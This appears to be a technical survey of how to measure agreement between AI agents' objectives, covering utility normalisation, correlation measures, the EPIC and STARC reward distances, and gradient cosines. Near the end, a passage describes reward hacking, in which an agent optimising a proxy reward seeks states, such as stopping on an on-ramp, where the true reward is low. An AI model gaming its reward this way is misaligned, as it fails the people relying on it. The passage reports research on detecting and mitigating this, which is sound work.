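# Measuring alignment among several AI agents' objectives, from pairs to groups

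## How an agent's objective becomes a vector

AI agents increasingly act in the same world. Self-driving cars share roads, and software assistants negotiate meeting times with one another. Each agent pursues its own objective, so it would be useful to measure how far those objectives agree. Most existing measures compare two agents at a time. Three agents that agree in pairs may or may not agree as a group, depending on how closely each pair agrees. Working this out requires a way to calculate agreement. The usual method is to write each objective as a list of numbers, called a vector, and measure how nearly the vectors point in the same direction.

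### Outcomes, lotteries and utility

Take three software agents that negotiate over a street on behalf of a grocer, the residents and a courier firm. Two matters are open: whether the council resurfaces the road, and whether lorries may deliver at night. That makes four outcomes, where an outcome is one complete way for things to turn out, as far as the agents care. An agent's objective, or utility function, gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose the numbers are these:

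| Outcome | Grocer's agent | Residents' agent | Courier's agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resurfacing only | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Night deliveries only | 3 | −3 | 4 |
| Both | 7 | 1 | 7 |

If the numbers recorded only the order of preference, they would be too weak for most purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows this with two coin flips. A flip between options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and a flip between options numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four options in the same order but raises the second average to 5, above the first.

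Decision theorists use preferences over lotteries to assign outcomes numbers that represent more than their order. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok is then three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on that person's scale. It gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or 4 if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5. The second scale is four times the first plus one, and both represent the same preferences.

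In general, if u is a utility function, a is a positive number and b is any number, then the expected utility of a lottery under au + b is a times its expected utility under u, plus b. The difference in expected utility between any two lotteries is multiplied by a, so no preference changes. (A negative a would reverse every preference.) The textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) proves the converse, that two utility functions representing the same preferences over lotteries can differ only by a positive multiple and a constant. So every column of the table contains two arbitrary choices, a zero point and a unit.

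### From a column of numbers to a direction

There are two common ways to turn an objective into a value vector. One is to list the value of each outcome from the agent's column in the table, which gives (0, 4, 3, 7) for the grocer's agent. The other is to give a weight to each feature of the world. For the grocer's agent, resurfacing is worth 4 and night deliveries are worth 3, so its vector is (4, 3). The residents' agent has (4, −3) and the courier's has (3, 4). Multiplying each weight by the amount of its feature and adding the results gives the numbers in the table. When the world is complicated, a list of feature weights is far shorter than a list of outcomes, but it only works if each feature is worth the same whatever else happens. If the grocer wanted night deliveries only on a smooth road, no pair of weights would reproduce the column.

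The dot product of two vectors is what one gets by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For the grocer's and residents' agents, using feature weights, it is 4 × 4 + 3 × (−3) = 7. Its size depends on the lengths of the vectors, so the cosine divides those out:

$$\cos(v,w)=\frac{v\cdot w}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}$$

The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself, which is 5 for all three agents here. The cosine of the grocer's and residents' agents is therefore 7/25, or 0.28. A cosine ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (a right angle) to −1 (opposite directions). The grocer's and courier's agents have a cosine of 0.96, and the residents' and courier's agents have a cosine of 0.

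A cosine of 0 has a concrete meaning if the council can resurface any stretch of road and permit any number of night deliveries. Move the street along the courier's vector, three parts resurfacing to four parts deliveries, and the residents' agent gains 3 × 4 from the first and loses 4 × 3 from the second. It ends up indifferent. (When utility does not come in fixed weights, the same reasoning still works for small changes, with gradients in place of the weights.)

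### Why the vectors need normalising

The formula gives misleading results when applied to the raw columns of the table. The grocer's (0, 4, 3, 7) and the residents' (0, 4, −3, 1) have a cosine of about 0.32. Adding 100 to every entry in both raises the cosine to 0.9996, even though neither agent's preferences have changed. Moving the zero point far enough could make almost any two agents look almost perfectly aligned.

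The solution is to fix the zero point and the unit by rule. Subtracting each column's mean gives (−3.5, 0.5, −0.5, 3.5) for the grocer and (−0.5, 3.5, −3.5, 0.5) for the residents. Both vectors have length 5 and their dot product is 7, so the cosine is 0.28, and adding a constant to either column beforehand doesn't change it. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, give a general method, which subtracts a shift that moves along with the utilities and then divides by a measure of the size of what is left. They show that this method makes two objectives identical exactly when they represent the same preferences. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes becomes the zero vector, which has no direction, so its cosine with any other vector is undefined.

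Feature weights are easier to normalize, because adding a constant to utility doesn't change them. Only their scale is arbitrary. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) fixes the scale in two ways, by making the weights sum to 1 or by making the vector's length 1. For the grocer's agent, these give (4/7, 3/7) and (0.8, 0.6), which lie on the same ray from the origin. The paper doesn't allow negative weights, so its method couldn't represent the residents' agent.

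*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) treats an objective over n options as a point in n-dimensional space. The objectives that rate every option equally form a straight line through the origin. Subtracting the mean moves a point parallel to that line, onto the plane (or its equivalent in n dimensions) that passes through the origin perpendicular to it. The point's distance from the line stays the same, and that distance measures how widely the objective spreads the options apart. In one of the paper's examples, three objectives rate two options at (−4, 1), (3, 4) and (4, 1). After subtraction these become (−2.5, 2.5), (−0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −1.5). When they are scaled to the same length, the first two become the same point and the third is directly opposite. With two options, then, agents that prefer one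 option to the other either agree completely or oppose each other completely, and partial agreement requires at least three options.

*STARC* (2023), a framework for comparing the reward functions used to train AI systems, provides one reason to use the angle in particular. After a suitable projection, the angle between two reward functions gives upper and lower bounds on the worst loss from maximising one when the other is what counts.

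### What normalisation leaves open

In the street example, feature weights and outcome numbers gave the same cosine because the list of outcomes contains every combination of the two features exactly once. With a different list, the cosine over outcomes can change even though the feature weights stay the same. If the council has already settled the resurfacing and only night deliveries remain undecided, the grocer's and residents' agents have a cosine of −1 over the remaining outcomes. If only the resurfacing remains undecided, their cosine is 1.

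Splitting an outcome by a detail that no agent cares about can change the cosine. If "night deliveries only" is split into two outcomes, one with red lorries and one with blue, the cosine of the residents' and courier's agents over outcomes drops from 0 to about −0.05. If "both" is split instead, it rises to about 0.05. An outcome-based cosine therefore always depends on a decision about how much each outcome counts, and for agents near a right angle that decision can determine whether they appear to agree or clash. MacAskill and colleagues face the same problem and acknowledge that their method needs a measure over all possible options.

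Researchers also disagree about what unit to measure each objective in. The choice doesn't affect a cosine, which ignores length, but it matters a good deal when objectives are added together. MacAskill and colleagues were writing about a person torn between moral theories, where each theory plays the part of an agent. The obvious rule gives every theory's best option a 1 and its worst a 0. They object that this gives too much influence to theories that sort all options into just two categories. Someone 99% sure of a utilitarianism whose best and worst outcomes are very far apart, and 1% sure that lying is absolutely wrong, would have to rate a lie as badly as ten billion lives of agony, and so could not lie to a murderer at the door. They prefer to give every theory the same variance. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by a collaborator on the same work, leans towards the best-and-worst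 rule. Its author finds that rule conceptually odd but formally the best behaved, because adding duplicate options changes the variance but not the best and worst scores. The disagreement seems unresolved.

All of these rules discard strength of feeling, if such a thing exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two people can have identical preferences over every lottery while one finds Cardiff a dream come true and the other finds it the best of a bad lot. If the residents' column is multiplied by ten, their preferences don't change, but the outcome with the highest total changes from "both" to "resurfacing only". Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, argue that such totals make sense only when all the utilities share a unit, for instance when one more unit of some good raises every agent's utility by one. But there may be several possible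 shared units, and they can rank the same outcomes differently. Equalising the spread doesn't guarantee that everyone gains either. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which studies compromise between agents with different utility functions, notes that variance normalisation can leave a party expecting to lose from the deal. In the street example, all three columns have the same spread and "both" has the highest total, but if the council was going to resurface the road anyway, choosing "both" lowers the utility of the residents' agent by 3 and gives it nothing in return.

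### Three things "aligned" can mean

Some comparisons need no shared unit. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves no agent worse off and at least one better off. Going from "neither" to "resurfacing only" is one, with gains of 4, 4 and 3. Multiplying any column by a positive number changes the size of a gain but never its sign, so the change is still a Pareto improvement after any permitted rescaling. No other outcome in the table is a Pareto improvement on "resurfacing only", because each leaves the residents' agent worse off.

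The residents' and courier's agents do not have similar preferences, since their cosine is 0, but there is a change both would welcome. The word "aligned" tends to blur these two ideas. A third idea concerns what happens when each agent makes its own choice. In an example from Sourbut and colleagues, two self-driving cars each pick a route, the autobahn or the beachfront. The autobahn is worth 6 and the beachfront 2, but if both cars choose the same road, congestion lowers the value for each by 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. So two cars on the autobahn get 3 each, two on the beachfront get 0 each, and cars that split up get 6 and 2.

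Whether these cars are aligned depends on whether we measure how similar their preferences are, look for a change that helps both, or predict what they will do. Over the four outcomes, counted equally, their normalised vectors have a cosine of about 0.15, so their preferences are a little more alike than not. A coin toss that sends one car to each road gives both an expected 4, which both prefer to the 3 they get in a jam. But if they choose separately, they end up in the jam, because each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does. If the other car takes the autobahn, joining it gives 3 and the beachfront gives 2. If the other takes the beachfront, the autobahn gives 6 and the beachfront gives 0.

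None of this shows whether the agents serve the people they act for. Sourbut and colleagues measure separately how closely each agent matches its own principal (the person who delegates to it) and how closely the agents match one another. They prove that either measure can take any value from 0 to 1 while the other stays fixed. If all three street agents had the objective of allowing lorries at every hour, their cosines would all be 1, but the lorries would keep the residents awake. Conversely, agents that represent their principals perfectly will disagree whenever their principals do.

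In game theory, the two ends of the scale correspond to common-payoff and constant-sum games. In a common-payoff game, every agent has the same utility function, so all the normalised vectors coincide and every cosine is 1. In a constant-sum game, the utilities add up to the same total in every outcome, so whatever one agent gains, the others must collectively lose. With two agents, the normalised vectors are exactly opposite and their cosine is −1. With three agents, the vectors add up to zero after subtracting each vector's mean. If they also have equal lengths, each pair has a cosine of −0.5, so no two agents are exactly opposed even though no change can benefit all three.

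## Measuring the similarity of two objectives

The cosine is one of several measures that researchers use for the similarity of two objectives, and these measures can give very different values for the same pair of agents. For example, suppose two software agents divide the time on one computer between two research teams. The four possible outcomes are that team B gets most of the time, the teams get equal shares, team A gets most of the time, or the university buys a second machine. Team A's agent rates these outcomes (0, 1, 2, 10) and team B's agent rates them (2, 1, 0, 10). The agents have exactly opposite preferences about how to split the existing machine, but both would much prefer that the university buy a second one.

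| Measure | All four outcomes | The three splits only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw cosine | 0.96 | 0.2 |
| Covariance | 14.7 | −0.67 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.94 | −1 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.2 | −1 |
| Kendall rank correlation | 0 | −1 |

The raw cosine depends on each agent's arbitrary zero point, as in the street example. This is why two agents with opposite preferences over the three splits score 0.2.

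Covariance avoids this by subtracting each list's mean first. If outcome i has weight pᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(u,w)=\sum_i p_i\,(u_i-\bar u)(w_i-\bar w)$$

where ū and w̄ are the weighted means. Adding a constant to either list now changes nothing, but doubling one list doubles the covariance. The sign is therefore meaningful and the size isn't, unless the two utilities share a unit.

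The Pearson correlation, usually written ρ, is the covariance of the two lists divided by the product of their standard deviations. It equals the cosine of the angle between the lists after subtracting each list's mean. For the two agents, the covariance is 14.69 and each variance is 15.69, so the correlation is 0.94.

Rank correlations use only the order of the outcomes. Spearman's is the Pearson correlation of the outcomes' positions in each agent's ranking, here (1, 2, 3, 4) and (3, 2, 1, 4). Kendall's subtracts the number of pairs of outcomes that the agents order oppositely from the number they order the same way, then divides by the total number of pairs. The agents agree on the three pairs that include the second machine and disagree on the other three, so the result is 0. If the second machine were worth 3 to each agent instead of 10, the Pearson correlation would fall from 0.94 to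 0.2, and at 1,000 it would be almost 1. Neither rank correlation would change in either case.

Ignoring the strength of preferences makes sense when only their order can be trusted. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses a measure based only on order, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, to compare objectives that a program has learned from ratings with the true ones. The coefficient is 1 when two objectives rank a set of recorded behaviours identically and −1 when they rank them in reverse. The paper's method scores 0.72 on a simulated walking task and 0.63 on a standing task, the best of five methods on both, but 0.60 on a running task, where another method scores 0.88. Order isn't enough for agents that face risky choices, because an agent's willingness to gamble an equal split for a chance at the second machine depends on the strength of its preferences.

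### How much each outcome counts

There is another way to write the covariance, as a sum over pairs of outcomes:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(u,w)=\sum_{i<j} p_i\,p_j\,(u_i-u_j)(w_i-w_j)$$

A pair contributes a positive amount if both agents prefer the same member, and a negative amount if they prefer different ones. In the example, before weighting, the three pairs of splits contribute −6 in total and the three pairs with the second machine contribute 241. The correlation is 0.94 because the agents' three agreements are much larger than their three disagreements.

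The weights decide how much each pair matters. Give the second machine a weight of p and share the rest equally among the splits. Over the splits alone, each agent's utility has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2/3, and the covariance is −2/3. The second machine is 9 above that mean for both agents, which adds 81p(1−p) to the covariance and to both variances. After cancelling common factors,

$$\rho=\frac{243p-2}{243p+2}$$

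This is 0.94 when p is 1/4, 0.10 when p is 1%, zero when p is about 0.8%, and −1 when p is 0, even though everyone's preferences are the same in each case.

Most pairs of agents are open to the same manipulation. Suppose two agents order at least one pair of outcomes the same way and at least one pair in opposite ways. Putting nearly all the weight on the pair they agree about brings the correlation arbitrarily close to 1, and putting it on the pair they dispute brings it arbitrarily close to −1. Shifting the weight gradually between these extremes produces every value in between, so any correlation strictly between −1 and 1 is possible, even if every outcome must keep some weight. If the agents order all outcomes identically, changing the weights can affect the size of the correlation but not its sign, because every term in the sum is zero or positive.

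Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, builds this dependence into the definition. The paper concerns who may decide on behalf of others, and it defines alignment between an affected agent and whoever controls a decision as

$$\alpha_i=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mu}(T_i,T_h)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{\mu}(T_i)\,\mathrm{Var}_{\mu}(T_h)}}$$

Here Tᵢ is the agent's objective, T_h is the controller's, and μ is a probability distribution over the relevant states of the world. This is the Pearson correlation again, but with μ as part of the definition, so an alignment score reported without μ is not fully specified. Farzulla requires both variances to be finite and above zero, and directs readers to a distance-based measure for constant objectives.

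The requirement matters in practice because, as Farzulla warns, researchers can set up an experiment with "opposed" agents whose objectives turn out not to be negatively correlated over the states the agents can actually reach. Farzulla also cautions against using mutual information, which measures how well one quantity predicts another. An agent that always does the reverse of what another wants is as predictable as one that always does what the other wants, so mutual information can't distinguish between them.

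Anyone who declares a weighting still has to choose one. Sourbut and colleagues consider weighting outcomes by how likely they are when the agents act in their own interests, but reject this because those outcomes depend on the agents' capabilities as well as their preferences. They argue that a game's outcome doesn't change how far the players' preferences differ, and they generally assume that every outcome has some weight. That is reasonable for describing preferences. But if the university has frozen its budget, a score that depends on the second machine is of little use for understanding the meeting at which the two agents divide the computer. Anyone unsure of the budget can report a range. If the chance of a second machine is between 1% and 25%, the correlation is between 0.10 and 0.94.

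### Close numbers and close preferences

The straight-line distance between two objectives, treated as points, is not a reliable measure of their similarity. The objectives (0, 0.001) and (0.001, 0) are very close together but rank the two outcomes in opposite ways, while (0, 1) and (0, 1000) are far apart but represent the same preferences.

Economists worked on a version of this problem before anyone compared the objectives of AI systems. Back's *Concepts of similarity for utility functions* (1986) defines a topology on utility functions, which specifies when a sequence of them converges to a limit. Unlike a correlation over a shared list of options, it allows the functions to have different sets of options. The paper uses an earlier representation theorem to match this space with a space of preference relations, so that convergence in one corresponds to convergence in the other. Schenone's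 *Final Topology for Preference Spaces* (2025) shows that whether a small change in utilities makes a small change in a model's results is generally a different question from whether a small change in preferences does. It studies the topology on preferences that makes the two questions equivalent.

A topology determines which objectives are arbitrarily near each other, but many different distances fit the same topology, so it can't tell us whether two given agents' objectives are 0.3 or 0.6 apart. The most developed work on distances whose values have known consequences is in reinforcement learning.

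### Reward functions that look different and mean the same

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a reward function, which assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each transition from state s to state s′ through action a. The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of its rewards after a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and between two policies the agent prefers the one with the higher expected return.

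Adding a constant or changing the unit leaves those preferences alone, as with any utility function. Rewards have a further freedom, potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, and replace R with

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Suppose γ is 0.9 and one room has a potential of 10 while everywhere else has 0. A robot that enters the room collects an extra 9. If it leaves on the next step, it loses 10, which discounts to 9. If it stays forever, it loses 1 per step, which also adds up to 9 after discounting. The discounted losses cancel the bonus whatever the robot does.

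Over an infinite course of events, shaping changes the return only by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This is a constant only if every course of events starts in the same state. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves that for any two distributions over courses of events whose starting states are distributed differently, some potential reverses the order of preference between them. Correlating two agents' total returns is therefore risky. When Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* on a simulated point that moves along a line, they got a distance of 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1, between two rewards that differ only by shaping.

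### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues' own measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison or EPIC, removes the shaping before it compares anything. This step is canonicalisation: it replaces each reward function with a standard representative of all the functions that differ from it by shaping. The formula is

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\bigr]$$

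where S, S′ and A are states and actions picked independently at random from chosen distributions. To see why it works, let m be the average potential of a random state. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term. It adds γ²m − γΦ(s′) to the second, Φ(s) − γm to the third and γm − γ²m to the fourth. These sum to zero, so a reward and its shaped version have the same canonical form.

EPIC then takes the Pearson correlation ρ of the two canonical rewards over a weighted collection of transitions, the coverage distribution, and converts it into a distance:

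$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

This distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for opposite ones and about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones. Geometrically, it is half the straight-line distance between two vectors of length 1. The square root ensures that the distance between two objectives is never more than the sum of their distances to a third, a property called the triangle inequality. For example, take three objectives at angles of 0°, 60° and 120°. Neighbouring objectives correlate at 0.5, and the outer two correlate at −0.5. If the distance were 1 − ρ, the two distances between neighbours would add up to 1, but the outer two would be 1.5 apart. With the square root, neighbours are 0.5 apart and the outer two are 0.87 apart. The triangle inequality also means that strong enough agreement carries over from pair to pair. If A and B correlate at 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C must correlate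 at 0.6 or more.

Sourbut and colleagues measure the alignment of two utility functions with nearly the same formula. They take 1 minus half the distance between the normalised vectors. This equals 1 − D when the utilities are centred and lengths are measured in the ordinary way. Their two self-driving cars, whose cosine is about 0.15, would score 0.35 on this scale. The higher number doesn't indicate more agreement, since a cosine of 0 would score 0.29.

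EPIC's canonical form draws the random states S and S′ independently, so it includes rewards for transitions that can't happen, such as a robot jumping across a building. Gleave and colleagues did this on purpose, since a transition that is impossible in training might become possible elsewhere. Wulfe and colleagues object, in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), that a learned reward function was not trained on such transitions and gives inaccurate values for them. Their alternative, DARD, uses the environment's dynamics to pick the next states.

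### What a small distance guarantees

Suppose agent A has to live with the policy that is best for agent B. A's regret is the return it loses compared with its own best policy. Gleave and colleagues prove that

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\;D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

where ‖R_A‖₂ is the size of A's reward function. K has to be large enough that K times the coverage weight of any transition is at least the probability that either agent's best policy makes that transition at any given time. If the coverage distribution neglects something that one of the policies does often, K is large and the guarantee is weak.

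The bound is loose even in favourable cases. In a world with ten states and two actions, K can be as high as 200 with equal weights on all transitions. With γ at 0.9, the bound then multiplies the distance by 32,000 times the size of the reward, so it is informative only when the distance is tiny. It still establishes that regret goes to zero as the distance does, and it requires no knowledge of how the environment works.

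No such measure can provide a guarantee in the other direction for every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies get the same expected reward and regret is zero, however much the objectives differ. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem in *STARC* by fixing the environment first. In a fixed environment, one more kind of change to a reward function leaves the ranking of policies the same. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 10 for reaching one and 0 for the other has the same expected value as a reward of 5 for each. Two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if they differ by some combination of this kind of redistribution, potential shaping and multiplication by a positive constant.

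A STARC distance removes all three. One version replaces the reward for taking action a in state s with the advantage of that action, meaning how much better it is to take a once and then follow some fixed policy than to follow the fixed policy throughout. It then scales the results to the same size and measures the distance between them. The main theorem is that if agent 2 likes policy π₂ at least as much as π₁, then

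$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\;\le\;U\,\bigl(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\bigr)\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

where J₁ is agent 1's expected return, d is the STARC distance and U is a constant. A matching theorem proves that for some pair of policies the loss is at least another positive constant times the same quantity. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret in that environment.

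The bracket on the right is the gap between agent 1's best and worst policies, and the paper's criticism of EPIC is based on this gap. A reward function can contain very large values even when every policy collects almost the same total reward. EPIC's bound scales with the size of those values, so it may allow agent 1 to lose nearly everything it could have gained. The paper also shows that DARD can give a positive distance to two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions.

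The geometry is the same as in the street example. Each policy has a list of how often, with discounting, it makes each transition, and its expected return is the dot product of that list with the list of rewards. The lists for all available policies form a many-sided solid. The similarity of two objectives depends on the angle between their reward vectors after projecting them onto the directions in which that solid extends. The projection removes differences between the objectives in directions that no policy can reach.

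Skalse and colleagues tested how well three distances correlate with regret, using 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance of the same form. The details of the calculation mattered more than the choice between the three. With a badly chosen norm, the correlation for EPIC's canonical form fell to 0.052. In a larger simulated robot-arm task, they had to estimate STARC from samples, and got about 0.90 between two rewards whose true distance was 0 and 1.71 between exact opposites. These estimates put the pairs in the right order, but they can't be used as absolute measures of disagreement.

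All of these theorems concern one decision-maker. For two agents in a shared environment, one can treat their joint actions as the choices of a single controller. The distance then compares what each agent would want that controller to do. It doesn't predict what happens when each agent controls only its own actions, a setting Skalse and colleagues leave to future work.

### Distances in practice

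The choice of weighting can also make EPIC distance misleading. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function for a maze, called Mirage, that matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal. They measured its EPIC distance from the true reward with three coverage distributions. The distance was 0.017 on transitions from a policy that moves at random, 0.00005 on transitions from an expert policy that goes straight to the goal, and 0.397 on transitions from a mixture of the two. The expert result was no larger than the error in measuring the true reward against itself. Only the mixture visited the spot often enough to reveal the difference, and agents trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst of the learned rewards.

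The same experiment gave encouraging results for ordinary learned rewards. Two methods produced rewards with distances below 0.07 (under random movement), and agents trained on them did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The other two rewards had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and agents trained on them did far worse. The ranking of the four learned rewards was the same under all three coverage distributions.

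More recent results are mixed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) applies EPIC to reward functions that an automated search had improved over several rounds. The trained agents got better, but the rewards didn't move towards the reference reward, and distance from the reference was almost unrelated to benchmark score (the rank correlation was −0.08 on one set of tasks and +0.08 on the other). This counts against treating distance as a stand-in for performance. It doesn't refute EPIC's theorem, because two rewards can be far apart even when the same behaviour is optimal under both in a particular environment. The study also took its transitions from a competent policy, which is the kind of narrow coverage that hid Mirage.

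Other researchers have adapted EPIC's distance or applied it to new kinds of reward. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) compares rewards when transitions are sparse and, like EPIC, treats rewards that differ only by potential shaping as equivalent. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) compares rewards that depend only on the state by applying the formula √((1−ρ)/2) directly to the predicted and true values. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that its training method brings rewards from vision-language models closer to the true reward in every environment tested.

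A high correlation between two objectives can also disappear when an agent optimises one of them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) studies agents that optimise a stand-in for the true reward, where the two correlate over the states that some base policy visits. In its traffic example, the base policy imitates human drivers, who hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so those states have almost no weight in the correlation. An agent that optimises the stand-in seeks out such states because the stand-in is high there, but the true reward is low. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates the resulting definition of reward hacking, in which the optimised policy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Correlated Proxies* proposes penalising the agent for departing from the base policy's states, and proves a lower bound on the improvement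 in true reward that depends on how far the agent departs from them.

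## Comparing objectives near the present state

A correlation between two objectives requires a list of outcomes and a weight for each. In a large world, both are hard to obtain. An alternative is to start from the world's present state and compare only small changes to it. Suppose the state is a point x whose coordinates are the amounts of various features, and an agent's utility u varies smoothly with them. The gradient g at x lists how fast u rises per unit of each feature. For a small change δ,

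$$u(x+\delta)\approx u(x)+g\cdot\delta$$

Near x, any smooth utility behaves like a utility in the street example, with the entries of its gradient as the fixed feature weights. The local alignment of agents A and B is the cosine of the angle between their gradients, g_A and g_B.

If A moves the world a short distance t along its own gradient, B's utility changes by about t‖g_B‖ times this cosine. So a small step that is ideal for A helps B if the cosine is positive and harms B if it is negative. Even with a negative cosine, a small step in the direction halfway between the two gradients helps both agents, unless the cosine is exactly −1. (This assumes that only one agent moves at a time. Simultaneous moves have further effects.)

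The local cosine requires only the order of each agent's preferences, while a correlation also relies on preferences over lotteries. This is because a smooth, strictly increasing transformation of a utility doesn't change the direction of its gradient, as long as the transformation's slope isn't zero. For example, an agent that minimises its distance from a target has the same gradient direction as one that minimises the squared distance.

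### How far the approximation holds

Suppose u has curvature at most L, meaning that its slope along any straight line changes by at most L per unit of distance. In a direction d of length 1, the slope starts at g·d, so after a distance s it is still at least g·d − Ls. Adding up the slopes over a step of length t gives

$$u(x+td)-u(x)\;\ge\;t\,(g\cdot d)-\tfrac{L}{2}t^2$$

The right side is positive as long as

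$$t<\frac{2\,(g\cdot d)}{L}$$

so every shorter step in that direction helps the agent. The guaranteed gain is largest at half this length. Kretzu, Ullrich and Efroni (2025), in *Simple Optimizers for Convex Aligned Multi-Objective Optimization*, give the same inequality for losses, which an agent wants to lower.

For two agents, the safe step is the shorter of their two limits. If d is the direction of A's gradient, B's limit is 2‖g_B‖/L times the cosine between the two gradients. When the cosine is positive but low, B gains slowly and may stop gaining after a short distance. When it is 0, no step along d is guaranteed to benefit B.

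### Two agents with different targets

Suppose A wants the state to be near (1, 0) and B wants it near (−1, 0). Each agent's loss is the squared distance from the state to that agent's target, and its utility is minus the loss. The gradient of each agent's utility is then twice the vector from the present state to that agent's target.

| State | A's gradient | B's gradient | Cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
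| (0, 10) | (2, −20) | (−2, −20) | 0.98 |
| (0, 1) | (2, −2) | (−2, −2) | 0 |
| (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | −1 |

The curvature is 2 everywhere. At (0, 10), both utilities have a slope of 20 in the downward direction, so any downward step shorter than 2 × 20/2 = 20 helps both agents. The bound is exact here because a step of 20 ends at (0, −10), which is as far from each target as the starting point is.

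B would also benefit from letting A steer from (0, 10). As A heads straight for its own target, B's loss falls from 101 to 3.96 over the first 98% of the trip, then rises to 4. But from (0, 1), where the cosine is 0, letting A steer would raise B's loss from 2 to 4. At a general point (p, q), the dot product of the gradients is 4(p² + q² − 1), so the agents conflict inside the circle of radius 1 around the origin and agree outside it. Agents can agree far from their goals and conflict as they approach them, so testing these two only at distant starting points would miss the conflict.

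The cosine is −1 at every point between the two targets. The same is true for any two agents with smooth utilities wherever no change would benefit both, as long as neither gradient is zero. The cosine can be −1 even when little is at stake. If the targets were at (0.001, 0) and (−0.001, 0), the cosine at the midpoint would be −1, but each agent's loss there would be only one millionth.

A correlation over many states gives a different answer, which also depends on where one looks. If all points within a distance R of the origin count equally, the two utilities have a correlation of

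$$\rho=\frac{R^2-12}{R^2+12}$$

This is 0.79 when R is 10 and −0.85 when R is 1.

### The choice of coordinates

The local cosine depends on the units of the features, though not on the units of utility. Changing a feature's units can therefore change the cosine even when the agents' preferences and the state stay the same. At (0, 1), the agents' gradients are at a right angle, so their cosine is 0. If we measure the second feature in units a tenth as large, each unit matters a tenth as much, and the gradients become (2, −0.2) and (−2, −0.2), with a cosine of −0.98. If we use units ten times as large, the cosine is 0.98.

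Unless two gradients point in the same or opposite directions, a suitable linear change of coordinates can give them any chosen cosine strictly between −1 and 1. Only the values 1 and −1 are independent of the coordinates. The cosine can vary because an agent's gradient points in the direction of greatest gain per unit of distance, and distance depends on the coordinates. The effect of a particular change on an agent's utility doesn't depend on the coordinates, so neither does whether any change helps both agents.

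Weak pairwise agreement, where the gradients aren't exactly opposed, depends only on the agents' preferences near the present state. Strong pairwise agreement, where the cosine is zero or more, also depends on which changes we count as equally large. One reasonable rule is to scale the features so that a unit of change takes the same effort or money in every direction. Neural networks, where the coordinates are the network's parameters, often have no such natural scale. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, also rescales the step for each parameter separately, so the cosine of the raw gradients doesn't compare the steps Adam actually takes.

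### Gradient conflict in multi-task learning

Researchers have used the local cosine mostly to train one network on several tasks. Each task has its own loss, and the tasks share parameters. The tasks play the part of the agents, and the shared parameters play the part of the world. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, define two gradients as conflicting when their cosine is negative. Their method, PCGrad, then replaces each one with

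$$g_i-\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\lVert g_j\rVert^2}\,g_j$$

which removes the part of gᵢ that points against gⱼ. It does this for each task against every other task, in random order, and adds the results.

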